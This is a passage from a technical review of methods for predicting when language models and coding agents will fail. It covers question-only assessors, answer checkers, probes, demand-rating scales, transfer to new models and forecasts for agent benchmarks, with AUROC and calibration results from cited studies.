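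For Llama 3.1 8B, the shared question-only assessor had an AUROC of 0.781, compared with 0.735 for one trained only on that model's results. The shared assessor was also slightly better calibrated, with an ECE of 0.024 against 0.030. Other models' results therefore helped to predict Llama's failures, though the shared assessor's training data also included Llama's own results.

The shared assessor was trained on eight times as many graded answers, which accounts for some of its advantage. Xiao and colleagues checked this with a version that also took Llama's answer as input. When they trained both predictors until neither improved further, the shared assessor's advantage shrank from 0.033 to 0.018.

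Giving the predictor the subject model's name helped little. In a version of the predictor that read the question and the letter the model had chosen, removing the name lowered AUROC for Llama only from 0.852 to 0.847. AUROC for a single model ignores how strong that model is overall, so the name improves the ranking only if the predictor has learned that model's unusual strengths and weaknesses. This predictor could also judge the chosen letter from its own knowledge, so the name may matter more to a predictor that sees only the question.

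The same experiments bear on whether a model is the best reader of its own difficulties. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned pairs of models to predict, from the question alone, both their own success and each other's:

| Pair of models | Average AUROC, predicting itself | Average AUROC, predicting the other |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B | 0.755 | 0.743 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B | 0.729 | 0.720 |
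| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B | 0.738 | 0.733 |

Self-prediction had the higher AUROC in all three pairs, but by 0.013 at most. The AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B predicting itself was 0.719 in one set of runs and 0.730 in another, so differences this small may well be noise. At least for fine-tuned predictors, a different model of similar ability will do nearly as well. Probes have far fewer trained parameters, so this result doesn't show how much they gain from access to the subject model's activations.

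A model's name is useless to an assessor that wasn't trained on that model. Size and architecture would be more informative, but developers of commercial models often keep them secret. A better description may be the model's ability on each scale used to rate questions' demands. Zhou and colleagues report their main results for assessors trained separately on each model, though their supplement also includes a universal assessor. They also point out that combining a model's abilities with a question's demands could replace separate assessors.

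Their formula $S$ already does something like this, since it has the same form for every model. However, it ranked questions less well than forests trained for each model, especially for the distilled Qwen models. Estimating a new model's abilities also requires graded answers from that model.

### Adapting to a new model from 100 results

In *100 instances is all you need*, Pacchiardi and colleagues use a new model's results on a small, fixed set of questions to describe that model.

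1. Collect older models' graded results on a large set of questions.
2. Choose about 100 of those questions as the reference set.
3. Describe each older model by its string of 1s and 0s on the reference set, and each question by features computed from its embedding.
4. Train one classifier, the generic assessor, on every pairing of an older model with a training question.
5. Run the new model on the reference set only. Its 100 results and the features of any new question then give a forecast.

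Training minimises the same kind of sum as for a single subject model, but now over models as well as questions:

$$\sum_{j}\sum_{i} \ell\big(h_\varphi(g(m_j),\, f(p_i)),\, z_{j,i}\big)$$

Here $g(m_j)$ is model $j$'s string of reference results and $z_{j,i}$ is its recorded result on question $i$.

The researchers tried several ways of choosing the reference set. One sorts the training questions into clusters and takes the question nearest the centre of each. Another uses factor analysis to find a few underlying dimensions and takes the questions most strongly tied to each. Both can use the questions' embeddings, the older models' results, or difficulty estimates based on item response theory, a statistical method common in educational testing. None of these methods reliably beat drawing 100 questions at random, and performance levelled off at about that number.

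In seven of the nine tests, the version that did best in validation used a question's similarity to each reference question instead of its full embedding. This makes it fairly clear how the classifier can adapt to a new model. If the model failed the reference questions most similar to a new question, the classifier can lower its forecast of success.

On familiar kinds of question, an assessor trained on the new model's own results always did better than the generic one, but the gap was generally small. The generic assessor almost always matched or beat both the pooled baseline and an assessor trained only on the new model's 100 reference results. So the older models' results and those 100 results both helped it predict.

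The new model's own assessor used 3,000 graded answers on HELM-Lite and 26,270 on KindsOfReasoning, about 30 and 260 times as many as this approach needs. Thirty is the fairer estimate of the reduction, because cutting the KindsOfReasoning training set to 3,000 answers made little difference in most tests.

AUROC may also understate how useful the method is. A sample of 100 random results shows most clearly how strong the new model is overall, which AUROC does not take into account. Knowing this should improve calibration considerably, but the study did not measure calibration.

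No method was consistently best on unfamiliar tasks, and even the new model's own assessor sometimes did poorly. The reference set came from the training tasks, so it could contain 100 results on logic and common sense when the new questions were about arithmetic. Pacchiardi and colleagues think the generic assessor overfitted to its training tasks. They suggest using validation questions from a different source to choose between versions of it.

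The validation and test models had a similar mismatch. All four validation models for HELM-Lite had a close relative in the training data (Falcon 40B had Falcon 7B, for example), while the Claude and Llama test models had none. The researchers therefore picked the version that transferred best within families and tested it across families. Holding out all of one developer's models for validation might have led to a better choice.

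Other methods can adapt to a new model from a few results but cover fewer questions. tinyBenchmarks, a 2024 method for estimating benchmark scores from a small number of questions, can also predict success on individual questions, but only those with graded answers from earlier models. The generic assessor can make predictions for new questions without an answer key.

### Predictors that read the answer

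The strongest results for transfer come from checkers, which are given the model's answer and estimate whether it is right. *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned language models on graded answers and found that a model trained this way could also estimate when a different model was right.

Xiao and colleagues also trained one checker on all eight of their models. It beat checkers trained on a single model for all eight, with an average AUROC of 0.866 against 0.825 on MMLU. They then applied it to two models it had not been trained on. Ghasemabadi and Niu (2025), in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?*, ran a similar test with Gnosis, a small network that reads a model's activations and attention patterns over a whole answer. They trained it on Qwen3 1.7B and used it without further training to judge answers from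 the 4B and 8B versions.

| New model | Related models in training | Questions | AUROC of transferred checker | AUROC of own checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | none | MMLU | 0.876 | 0.853 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B and four Qwen2.5 models | MMLU | 0.877 | 0.876 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | competition mathematics | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen3 4B | Qwen3 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.81 | 0.82 |
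| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | TriviaQA | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 1.7B | MMLU-Pro | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Only Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, came from a family absent from the training data. Its result is impressive, but it covers one model on one benchmark. The training data included five other models from Qwen3-32B's family, and the checker itself was a fine-tuned Qwen3-8B.

The shared checker stayed calibrated on both of these new models. Its ECE was 0.017 for Phi-3-mini and 0.029 for Qwen3-32B, compared with 0.026 and 0.022 for their own checkers. This is consistent with the example in which every probability was too low, because a checker's forecasts depend on the model's answers and can rise when a stronger model answers better. An assessor given only the question would make the same forecasts for a strong unknown model as for a weak one.

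The probabilities did become less accurate when the questions changed. Xiao and colleagues applied the checker trained on MMLU to Llama 3.1 8B's answers on TriviaQA. Its AUROC was 0.896, nearly the same as the 0.895 of a checker trained on TriviaQA, but its ECE was 0.105, compared with 0.023 for the TriviaQA checker. Refitting the probabilities on 5% of the TriviaQA results, about 700 graded answers, lowered the ECE to 0.031 and left the AUROC unchanged.

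Ghasemabadi and Niu interpret the Gnosis result as a sign that errors leave the same internal pattern in models of different sizes, but their experiment doesn't quite establish this. The larger models' activations have more numbers per position than Gnosis was trained to take, so presumably the 1.7B model read the larger models' answers and Gnosis used the 1.7B model's activations. If so, the result shows that a small model's activations as it reads a text can reveal errors in it, whoever wrote it, but not whether the larger models' own activations carry the same signal.

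They also report that transfer works best between models that write in a similar style. A version of Gnosis trained on a model that reasons at length works better on other models that reason at length than on models that answer directly. They do not claim that it works on unrelated models.

Shared failures allow an assessor's ranking to transfer from one model to another, but they also cause a checker that relies on its own knowledge to accept wrong answers it would have given itself. Kim and colleagues found that language models acting as judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same developer.

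Goel and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be correct, compared with 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% and Llama 3.1 70B scored 51%. Across nine judges, each judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, even after controlling for those models' accuracy.

These judges were not trained on graded results. Such training should make a checker less likely to accept some plausible answers that are wrong, but it can't supply knowledge the checker lacks. If capable models' mistakes continue to become more alike, assessors may transfer between models more easily, but checkers may also accept more wrong answers.

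### How new the new models were

The HELM-Lite test is the strictest described here for question-only assessors, because no Claude or Llama model appeared in training or validation. The GPT-4 test is easier because all the training models came from the same developer as GPT-4, but harder because GPT-4 was far stronger than any of them. Neither test includes reasoning models, whose failures were the hardest to predict on withheld benchmarks.

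Leaving one developer's models out of the training set does not guarantee that they are unrelated to the models in it. Kim and colleagues found that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 chose the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though they knew of no published connection between the two. Distillation creates similar links when one developer trains a model on the output of another developer's model. Researchers can check for such links by measuring how much the errors of the test and training models overlap before they claim that an assessor works on a new family.

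One could use the ADeLe results for a stricter test by training an assessor on the OpenAI and Llama models, applying it to the four distilled Qwen models, and reporting AUROC and calibration before and after refitting on 100 graded answers. This would show whether the questions that are harder for the training models are also harder for an unfamiliar family of reasoning models, and how many of a new model's own results are needed to make the predicted probabilities accurate.

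## Which kinds of question leave failures least foreseeable

Among questions with a single right answer, demand levels help least in predicting failures on social-science knowledge, everyday knowledge, spatial problems and social situations. Assessors also predict poorly when success depends partly on chance, for example when a model has to guess a fact about a person from other facts about them. Some of the most surprising recorded failures were on short, simple-looking questions, but several of those questions have more than one right answer.

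The reason failures are hard to predict matters as much as the assessor's score. If an assessor lacks a useful feature, a better assessor may predict the failure, but no assessor can predict a random result. If the answer key is wrong, an answer marked as a failure may be correct.

### Steep and flat curves

Zhou and colleagues plotted every model's success rate against the level of demand on each of their 18 scales. Most questions make several demands at once, so at each level they kept only the questions on which no other demand had a higher rating. This left 3,785 of the 16,108 questions for knowledge of the natural sciences. They then fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the success rates. They define a model's ability on a scale as the demand level at which its curve crosses 50%, which is 4.3 for Llama 405B on the natural sciences scale.

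The steeper the curve, the more the demand level tells an assessor. Take two invented models, each tested on equal numbers of questions at five levels:

| Demand level | Success rate, steep curve | Success rate, flat curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 70% |
| 2 | 90% | 60% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 10% | 40% |
| 5 | 2% | 30% |

Both models have an ability of 3 and get half the questions right. An assessor that ranks the questions by demand level alone has an AUROC of 0.94 for the first model and 0.66 for the second.

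Zhou and colleagues found steep curves for attention and search (locating particular details in a text) and for judging what one does and doesn't know. The 15 models had similar curves on these scales, with success falling below 50% at around level 3 or 4. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident about questions with very low or very high ratings.

Even on these scales, it remains hard to predict whether a model will fail questions close to its ability. If every question in the table were at level 3, the AUROC would be 0.5 for both models. To test whether inaccurate ratings might explain the difficulty, Zhou and colleagues compared GPT-4o's ratings with the consensus of a human panel on about 50 questions per scale. The rank correlation between rating disagreements and GPT-4o's failures averaged −0.06, and they conclude that most of the uncertainty comes from demands close to the model's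 ability.

Some correlations are larger than that average, including 0.38 for applied-science knowledge and 0.29 for social-science knowledge. With so few questions, these could be due to chance, but inaccurate ratings may matter more for knowledge questions than for others.

The curves for social-science knowledge, which includes history, literature and philosophy, separated success from failure least well. Zhou and colleagues also correlated the level of each demand with success, using only questions where no other demand was higher. The correlation was stronger than 0.25 for 14 of the 18 demand scales, but weak for social-science knowledge, everyday knowledge, spatial reasoning and modelling other minds.

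They attribute this to the benchmarks, which rarely test these abilities. All four scales are among the five with the most questions rated 0, and only about 300 questions test the modelling of other minds. This explanation is reasonable, because demand predicts success less well when it varies little between questions, just as a medical model's AUROC falls when the patients are similar.

Questions about everyday knowledge probably have the same problem. Some benchmarks have uniformly low demands, including MCTACO and TimeDial, which test common sense about time. If nearly all the questions in a benchmark get similar low ratings, an assessor that uses only the ratings has little basis for ranking the questions.

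### Factual knowledge, mathematics and code

For factual questions, the ratings may also miss whether the model has learned the particular fact. A 4 for historical knowledge means only that the question calls for specialist knowledge. Two equally obscure questions can get the same rating even if the answer to one was common in the model's training data and the answer to the other was absent. In that case, more questions would not make the curve steeper.

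Kazei's results on TriviaQA give some support to this explanation, because his probes were more accurate than classifiers without access to activations. If activations show whether a model can recall a fact and the question does not, failures of factual recall are less random than they seem when predicted from the question alone.

Demand levels should predict failures better in mathematics, because knowledge of the formal sciences and logical reasoning are among the six ratings that Zhou and colleagues found most useful. Within mathematics, however, AUROC varies a lot between benchmarks. Lugoloobi and colleagues' probes did worse on GSM8K than on the harder problems in MATH for every model tested on both. Likely causes are wrong answer keys in GSM8K and too few failures for the probes to learn from.

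Failures on code are not consistently harder to predict than failures on mathematics. Probes did worse on programming problems than on MATH for GPT-OSS, but better for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These results don't show whether missing features or random variation matters more for code. Researchers could test this by recording how often repeated attempts at each problem succeed and comparing the probe's performance with the noise ceiling.

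### Unusual, long and guessable questions

Three of ADeLe's ratings cover things that can make a question harder without requiring more skill or knowledge. Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in books, in tests or on the internet, so a model may have memorised the answer to a question with a low rating. Volume grows with the logarithm of the time a competent person would need to read and complete the task. Unguessability is the chance of getting the answer wrong by guessing, which is 75% for an ordinary multiple-choice question with four options.

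Volume matters because small chances of error add up. If a model gets a simple sum right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it will pass a question that requires ten correct sums only about 60% of the time. The question's rating for quantitative reasoning is the same as for a single sum, so an assessor without the volume rating would greatly overestimate the model's chance of success.

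To see how much these ratings contribute, Zhou and colleagues trained assessors without them and assessors with nothing else. In each cell below, the first AUROC is for familiar benchmarks and the second for withheld ones:

| Ratings used | GPT-4o | o1 | Distilled Qwen 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 | 0.882 / 0.826 | 0.853 / 0.710 | 0.828 / 0.691 |
| All except atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.871 / 0.790 | 0.839 / 0.705 | 0.815 / 0.681 |
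| Only atypicality, volume and unguessability | 0.809 / 0.741 | 0.727 / 0.598 | 0.713 / 0.584 |

On familiar benchmarks, the other 16 ratings predict failures almost as well without these three. On new benchmarks, leaving the three out lowers AUROC by 0.036 for GPT-4o but by only 0.005 for o1. Format and length are less closely related to the reasoning models' failures than to GPT-4o's, or at least the relationship carries over less well to new questions.

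The assessors that used only these three ratings lost more than 0.12 on new benchmarks for both reasoning models. One possible reason is that a question's length and number of options help to identify its benchmark, which is no use when the benchmark is new.

The most useful ratings also differ between families. Zhou and colleagues measured this by shuffling one rating at a time among the questions and recording how much worse the forecasts became. For the Llama models, logical reasoning ranked second in importance and volume seventh. For the distilled Qwen models, neither was in the top ten, but knowledge of the natural and applied sciences was. This makes sense if training on long chains of reasoning removed many of the failures in logic but could not give small models knowledge they lacked. Failures on the same kind of question can therefore be foreseeable for one model and much less so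 for another.

### How much of the uncertainty is really random

Zhou and colleagues divide the remaining uncertainty into epistemic uncertainty, which better information could remove, and aleatoric uncertainty, which can't be reduced. The epistemic kind includes features nobody has rated yet and demand levels above 5, which the present scales combine into one. The researchers class lucky guesses, memorised questions, randomness in the model's output and sensitivity to wording as aleatoric.

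This division seems too pessimistic. Whether a model has memorised a question is a fixed fact about that model, and someone with access to the training data could search it for the question. Demand levels can't predict sensitivity to wording, because two phrasings of one question usually get the same ratings even if the model answers them differently. But an assessor that reads the text might learn which phrasings lead to failures, and a probe might detect the difference in the model's activations.

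Randomness in the output is harder to avoid. Many language models give varying answers even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make them always choose the most likely word. If a model gets a question right on half of its runs, the best forecast any assessor can make is 0.5.

### Moving from subject knowledge to reasoning puzzles

An assessor can also lack useful features because it was trained on the wrong kind of question. This may explain much of the drop when Pacchiardi and colleagues moved their embedding-based assessors from MMLU-Pro, which covers academic and professional subjects, to the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard. The test covered 5,761 questions and 38 open models, the newest from 2024.

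Calibration suffered most because forecasts of success based on one benchmark will be too high on a harder one, even if the ranking is perfect.

AUROC also fell, which suggests a problem with the features. An embedding mainly captures what a question is about, so the assessor can learn that a model is weak in law and strong in biology, but this helps little with a logic puzzle that resembles neither subject's questions. Pacchiardi and colleagues call for more abstract features and different ways of dividing the training data.

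Demand levels are one such abstract feature, and predictions based on them worsened much less on ADeLe's withheld benchmarks than predictions based on embeddings. Rating BIG-Bench Hard questions on the same scales would show whether missing features also explain the drop there.

### Confident mistakes on short questions

Pacchiardi and colleagues also looked at individual questions where the forecast was badly wrong. They used the pair of model and forecaster that allowed the most questions at an error limit of 20%, which was the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with a logistic regression on OpenAI's embeddings. They printed the five failures with the highest forecasts of success, from 0.94 to 0.97.

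All five questions are short, and most look straightforward. Pacchiardi and colleagues conclude that the model caused these failures, since the assessor's estimates were reasonable. The estimates do look reasonable, but at least three of the five questions seem to be faulty:

- One asks for another way to write 3 × (4 × 7), which is 84. The options include 21 × 4, 7 × 12 and 4 × 21, and all of them equal 84.
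- One asks for the two basic types of cell. The options include both "Prokaryotic and Eukaryotic" and the same answer with an older spelling.
- One asks what criterion-related validity is, a term for how well a test agrees with some outside measure. Several options describe a form of it, such as predicting performance or agreeing with another accepted test.

If GPT-4o chose one of the right answers and the key listed another, the grader marked a correct answer wrong. Given how the first question, the shirt problem, is worded, its forecast of 0.96 may have been right.

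The other two look more like real mistakes. The first asks which statement about meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, is false. The second describes a shop that buys two items for $5.25 and $6.50 and sells both for $10, and asks in what ratio it must buy them for the average markup to be 40% of the selling price. The average cost must then be $6, so the answer is 2 to 3, and one of the wrong options is 3 to 2.

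Even genuine failures on questions with a high forecast of success don't prove the assessor was overconfident. If its forecasts are well calibrated, the model will fail about one in 20 questions given a 0.95 chance of success. Choosing the five worst cases from a large test guarantees they look surprising. It also tends to pick out faulty questions, because real failures are rare among questions the model usually gets right.

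### Unexpected successes on legal questions

At the other extreme, Pacchiardi and colleagues printed the five questions that the model answered correctly despite the lowest forecasts of success. They describe such cases as very long questions, many about law or engineering, though all five they printed are about law. In one, a man breaks into an employee's house to recover computer equipment he believes she stole, and the model has to pick his best defence to a burglary charge. In another, two students trick their room-mate into reporting a fire they made up.

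These successes are less surprising than the failures. Their forecasts were between 0.35 and 0.39, which implies that the model would get more than a third of such questions right. Under the logarithmic penalty commonly used in training, the largest penalty among the five successes is about 1.0, compared with 3.4 among the five failures.

The most likely problem here is that the embedding lacks a feature the assessor needs. An embedding makes long legal questions easy to recognise, and the assessor can learn that GPT-4o often fails on those. The assessor may have much more trouble distinguishing a case that depends on a familiar rule from one that depends on an obscure exception.

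Better ratings may not solve this completely. In ADeLe, GPT-4o also correctly answered a legal question about how a student should deliver the papers for a lawsuit against her university. Both the human panel and GPT-4o itself had rated the question 5 for social-science knowledge. Zhou and colleagues suggest that either both ratings were wrong or the scales failed to capture something about the question. A lucky guess is also possible, though a blind guess among the nine options would be right only one time in nine.

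### Questions that people find easy

Some of the best-known failures are on questions people consider simple. Zhou and colleagues mention models that can solve very hard university mathematics but struggle with some basic arithmetic. *Recent progress on the science of evaluations*, a forum post by one of Zhou's co-authors, cites models that handle advanced mathematics but play long games such as Pokémon badly.

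The 2024 paper *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* found that people's predictions about models get worse as the models become more capable. Pacchiardi and colleagues also cite it as showing that success on difficult questions does not guarantee success on easy ones, even within the same domain.

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan studied how people generalise from what they have seen a model do. People tended to overestimate how well the model would do, especially with larger models and when mistakes had serious consequences. The paper argues that the best model is the one whose successes people can infer most reliably. Its results don't cover any model released after 2024.

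Both papers are about what people can predict. Pacchiardi and colleagues' definition of unpredictability also covers trained assessors. In simplified form, it is

$$Q = \min_{\hat{p}\,\in\,\mathcal{F}}\ \mathbb{E}\big[S(\hat{p}, v)\big]$$

where $v$ is the result, $\hat{p}$ is a forecast, $S$ is a penalty such as the Brier score, and $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of predictors allowed within a given budget. Unpredictability therefore depends on who or what is predicting. The same failures can have a high $Q$ when $\mathcal{F}$ contains only people's guesses and a low one when it contains trained assessors.

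Suppose a model answers 95% of short sums correctly when they are written in digits but only 20% when written in words. People may find the two versions equally easy and so be unable to tell which one the model is more likely to get wrong. An assessor trained on past results would quickly learn the difference, and would have an AUROC of 0.88 on an equal mixture of the two.

Such failures can arise when a question demands far more of one ability than the system has. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with an ability profile of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales. It will probably fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, because the second demand far exceeds the second ability. It will probably get a question with demands of 0, 1, 3 and 1 right, although the total is the same. Someone who judges difficulty by a general impression would miss the difference.

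Another of Zhou and colleagues' experiments provides some indirect evidence. They asked GPT-4o how difficult it thought each question was on a scale from 1 to 5 and trained assessors on that single number. On familiar benchmarks, the average AUROC was 0.729, compared with 0.838 for the full set of ratings. Perceived difficulty is therefore a useful guide to failures, but many failures that don't match it still follow a pattern. (GPT-4o's impression of difficulty may of course differ from a person's.)

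On withheld benchmarks, the full set of ratings mostly loses its advantage over the single difficulty rating for reasoning models. For the distilled Qwen 14B, the AUROC was 0.70 with the single rating and 0.69 with the full set. For o1, it was 0.67 and 0.71. The gap was larger for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, at 0.73 and 0.83. An assessor can find patterns in reasoning models' failures that the single rating doesn't capture, but so far these patterns have mostly not carried over to new kinds of question.

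### When the right answer is partly a matter of chance

Random variation is easiest to see when the question itself doesn't determine the answer. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, gave language models up to 1,000 rows, written as text, from each of 31 tables on subjects such as medicine, finance and social surveys. For each row, the model had to predict a missing yes-or-no fact. People with identical entries can have different outcomes, so even an ideal model would sometimes be wrong.

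The researchers tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and an early Mistral 7B. They also hid other columns in turn, for a total of 316 prediction tasks. They used AUROC to measure separately both how well each model predicted the missing fact and how well its confidence distinguished right predictions from wrong ones.

The model's skill at predicting the facts ranged from worse than guessing to above 0.9. For GPT-4o-mini, only 19% of this variation was between datasets, and the other 81% was between columns of the same dataset. So a model that predicts one column of a medical table well may do badly on another column.

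Much of this is due to differences in how predictable the columns are. When Ren and colleagues divided each AUROC by that of XGBoost, a standard method they trained on labelled data, the share of the variation that lay between datasets rose to 53%. Models do seem to be better at some subjects than others, but the differences between columns hide much of the effect.

Ren and colleagues predicted the model's own failures from its confidence, the larger of the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no". The AUROC ranged from about 0.4 to nearly 0.9 across tasks and was highest where the model was good at predicting the missing fact.

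A simple example shows why these two scores should rise together. If every person has a 60% chance of "yes", the best answer is always "yes", and nothing distinguishes the 40% of cases in which it is wrong, so the AUROC for predicting failures can't exceed 0.5. Now suppose the data are more informative, and the best answer is right 95% of the time for half of the people and 60% of the time for the rest. Most failures are then in the second group, and the highest possible AUROC rises to 0.75, which is still far from 1 even for an assessor that knows everyone's exact chances.

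But randomness can't explain an AUROC of 0.4, which is worse than guessing. Ren and colleagues found that the models' probabilities were often consistently too high or too low on a given task, which can make confidence misleading. Suppose half of the people have a 10% chance of "yes" and the model estimates 40%, while the other half have a 40% chance and the model estimates 70%. The model answers "no" for the first half with a confidence of 0.6 and is right 90% of the time, but it answers "yes" for the second half with a confidence of 0.7 and is right only 40% of the time.

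The model is more confident on the questions it more often gets wrong, so its confidence has an AUROC of 0.23. An assessor trained on graded results would learn that those questions are riskier and score 0.77 on the same failures. Ren and colleagues did not train a separate assessor, so their lowest scores show where a model's confidence predicts failure poorly, and some of those failures may still be foreseeable.

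## Predicting failure in long tasks carried out by agents

An agent is a language model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. If other models have already tried the task, their failure rate predicts well whether a new agent will fail. Reading the early part of the agent's own run has so far added little to this prediction. Much of this evidence covers models released in late 2025 or 2026, so it is newer than most of the evidence on single questions.

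### The task, the model and the run

Errors can build up over a long task. Suppose each of 50 steps carries a 1% chance of a mistake that would ruin the result if left uncorrected. An agent that never corrects itself succeeds about 61% of the time, while one that notices and repairs four mistakes out of five succeeds about 90% of the time. An early mistake may ruin the result or make no difference, depending on whether the agent repairs it, and the same agent can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next.

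*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) reports a pilot that measured the sources of variation in outcomes for two older Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each model tried each of 522 programming issues at least four times. An issue is a report of a bug or a missing feature, and the agent has to change the code so that it passes a set of tests. Differences in difficulty between issues explained 53% of the variation, and differences between runs explained 42%. Only 4.6% came from a model doing better on some issues than its general ability and their difficulty would suggest.

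These shares may be quite different for current models. They also depend on the choice of issues and models. If all the issues had been equally hard, difficulty would have explained nothing. Two models from one family also probably differ less in their strengths than models from different developers.

Forecasts can still be good when run-to-run variation accounts for a large share of the variance in outcomes. In the earlier example, with success rates of 90% on easy questions and 10% on hard ones, that share is 36%, yet the assessor's AUROC is 0.90.

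Run-to-run variation limits how accurate any forecast made before the run can be. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give a rough estimate of this limit for tau2-bench, a collection of tool-use tasks in settings such as retail and telecom. They used the agent's failure rate on each task to predict which runs failed. Across 18 combinations of setting, model and configuration, the median AUROC was 0.954 when the failure rate included the run being predicted and 0.855 when it did not. The true limit probably lies between these figures. The first is too high because each run helps to predict itself, and the second is probably too low because each failure rate is based on only about three other runs.

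If models' particular strengths matter so little, one model's results should help predict another's. A test of seven recent models is consistent with this. The best model solved 76.8% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from Python projects, and 86.8% were solved by at least one of the seven. Seven attempts will solve more issues than one even if the same issues are hard for every model, so the 10-point gap need not mean that different models suit different issues. When Shi and Assunção simulated models whose order of ability was the same on every issue, luck alone could produce a gap as large as the real one.

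Models specialise to some extent. In the pilot, when the weaker Llama model did better on an issue in one half of the runs, it did so again in the other half 44% of the time, compared with the 19% expected by chance. But this repeated advantage appeared on only about 15 of the 522 issues. On SWE-bench Verified, using each new issue's text to choose a model raised the success rate by 0.4 percentage points over always using the best model, well within the noise. Giving every failed issue to a second model raised it by 6.9 points, but this assumes every failure can be detected, and the gain comes from having another attempt.

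### Forecasts before the run

In the SWE-bench Verified experiment, seven models tried every issue once: GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, MiniMax-M2.5, GLM-5, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Shi and Assunção scored each issue by the share of 16 other models that had failed it. This score predicted the seven models' failures with an AUROC of 0.92, the highest in the experiment, even though it uses no information from the run itself.

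Nobody could use this score on a new task, because it requires 16 models' results on that task. It shows that an issue's difficulty for one set of models predicts its difficulty for another set well, but not that anyone can recognise a difficult issue in advance.

Results from a single other model can also help predict which tasks an agent will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues compared two open models, Laguna-XS.2 and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, that had each tried the same 500 programming tasks ten times. The models' success rates on individual tasks had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then replayed Qwen's recorded runs with a budget of two million tokens. They got 53 solved tasks by taking the tasks in turn, and about 167 by starting with those that looked most promising from Laguna's results. The second method also relied on each task's true average token use, which a user would have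 to estimate.

For a task that no model has tried, the forecast has to come from the task itself. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, built forecasts of this kind for four programming benchmarks. From past results, they estimated an ability $\theta$ for each agent and a difficulty $\beta$ for each task, so that

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(\theta - \beta)$$

They then trained a regression to predict $\beta$ from a language model's ratings of the task, such as how much specialist knowledge it requires. These are the AUROCs on tasks withheld from training:

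| Benchmark | Agent's average success rate | Task description | All task material | Difficulty estimated from results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 0.718 | 0.786 | 0.845 | 0.945 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.656 | 0.718 | 0.750 | 0.918 |
| GSO | 0.718 | 0.710 | 0.774 | 0.916 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0.732 | 0.789 | 0.799 | 0.932 |

Much of the AUROC comes from knowing which agents are strong, since each test pools many agents. The task description adds about 0.06 on three of the benchmarks and nothing on GSO, where the agent has to make software run faster. The scores from using all task material are less relevant to a user, because that material includes the tests and a correct solution.

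The forecasts were weaker on new benchmarks. Ratings trained on the other three benchmarks gave an AUROC of 0.696 on SWE-bench Pro and 0.743 on GSO, compared with 0.571 and 0.637 using only the model's average success rate.

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested prediction for a single agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B, on 6,306 programming tasks, so differences in ability between agents could not contribute to the result. A simple classifier given the issue's words and the project's name had an AUROC of 0.616. EarlyEval, a published predictor, reached up to 0.72 before the agent had taken any action. For one agent on new programming tasks, an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.7 therefore seems more realistic than 0.8.

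In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) show how misleading the pooled AUROC can be. They collected results for 497 agents on 5,230 tasks from 17 benchmarks, including web browsing, mathematics and computer security. Giving every task the same difficulty still produced an AUROC of 0.715, because some agents were much stronger than others. Giving each task its benchmark's average difficulty produced 0.806, although these averages can't distinguish between tasks in the same benchmark.

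They therefore put all the benchmarks on the same scale and measured the rank correlation between predicted and actual difficulty. Their best predictor combined several kinds of features, including how uncertain small language models were about each next word in a written analysis of the task. Its correlation was 0.40 on familiar benchmarks and 0.23 on withheld ones. If the difficulties roughly follow a bell curve, the predictor would put about 64% of task pairs in the right order on familiar benchmarks and 58% on withheld ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

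Human judgments of difficulty may predict failure better. LiveClawBench has 134 agent tasks in ten subject areas, which its designers sorted into three levels of difficulty. Across 17 models, the failure rate was 31% on the easiest level, 71% on the middle level and 96% on the hardest. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues found that the level and subject area predicted failure with an AUROC of 0.826, and that adding the model's identity raised this only to 0.845. But the designers knew their tasks far better than most users would, and 134 tasks is a small sample.

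An assessor could also use the time a person needs for a task. Ge and colleagues cite a 2026 paper by Liu and others, which found that difficulty estimated from models' results rises linearly with the logarithm of human completion time. That is a good reason to include completion time, but it doesn't show how well time alone would rank an agent's successes above its failures, or how to estimate the time for a task nobody has done.

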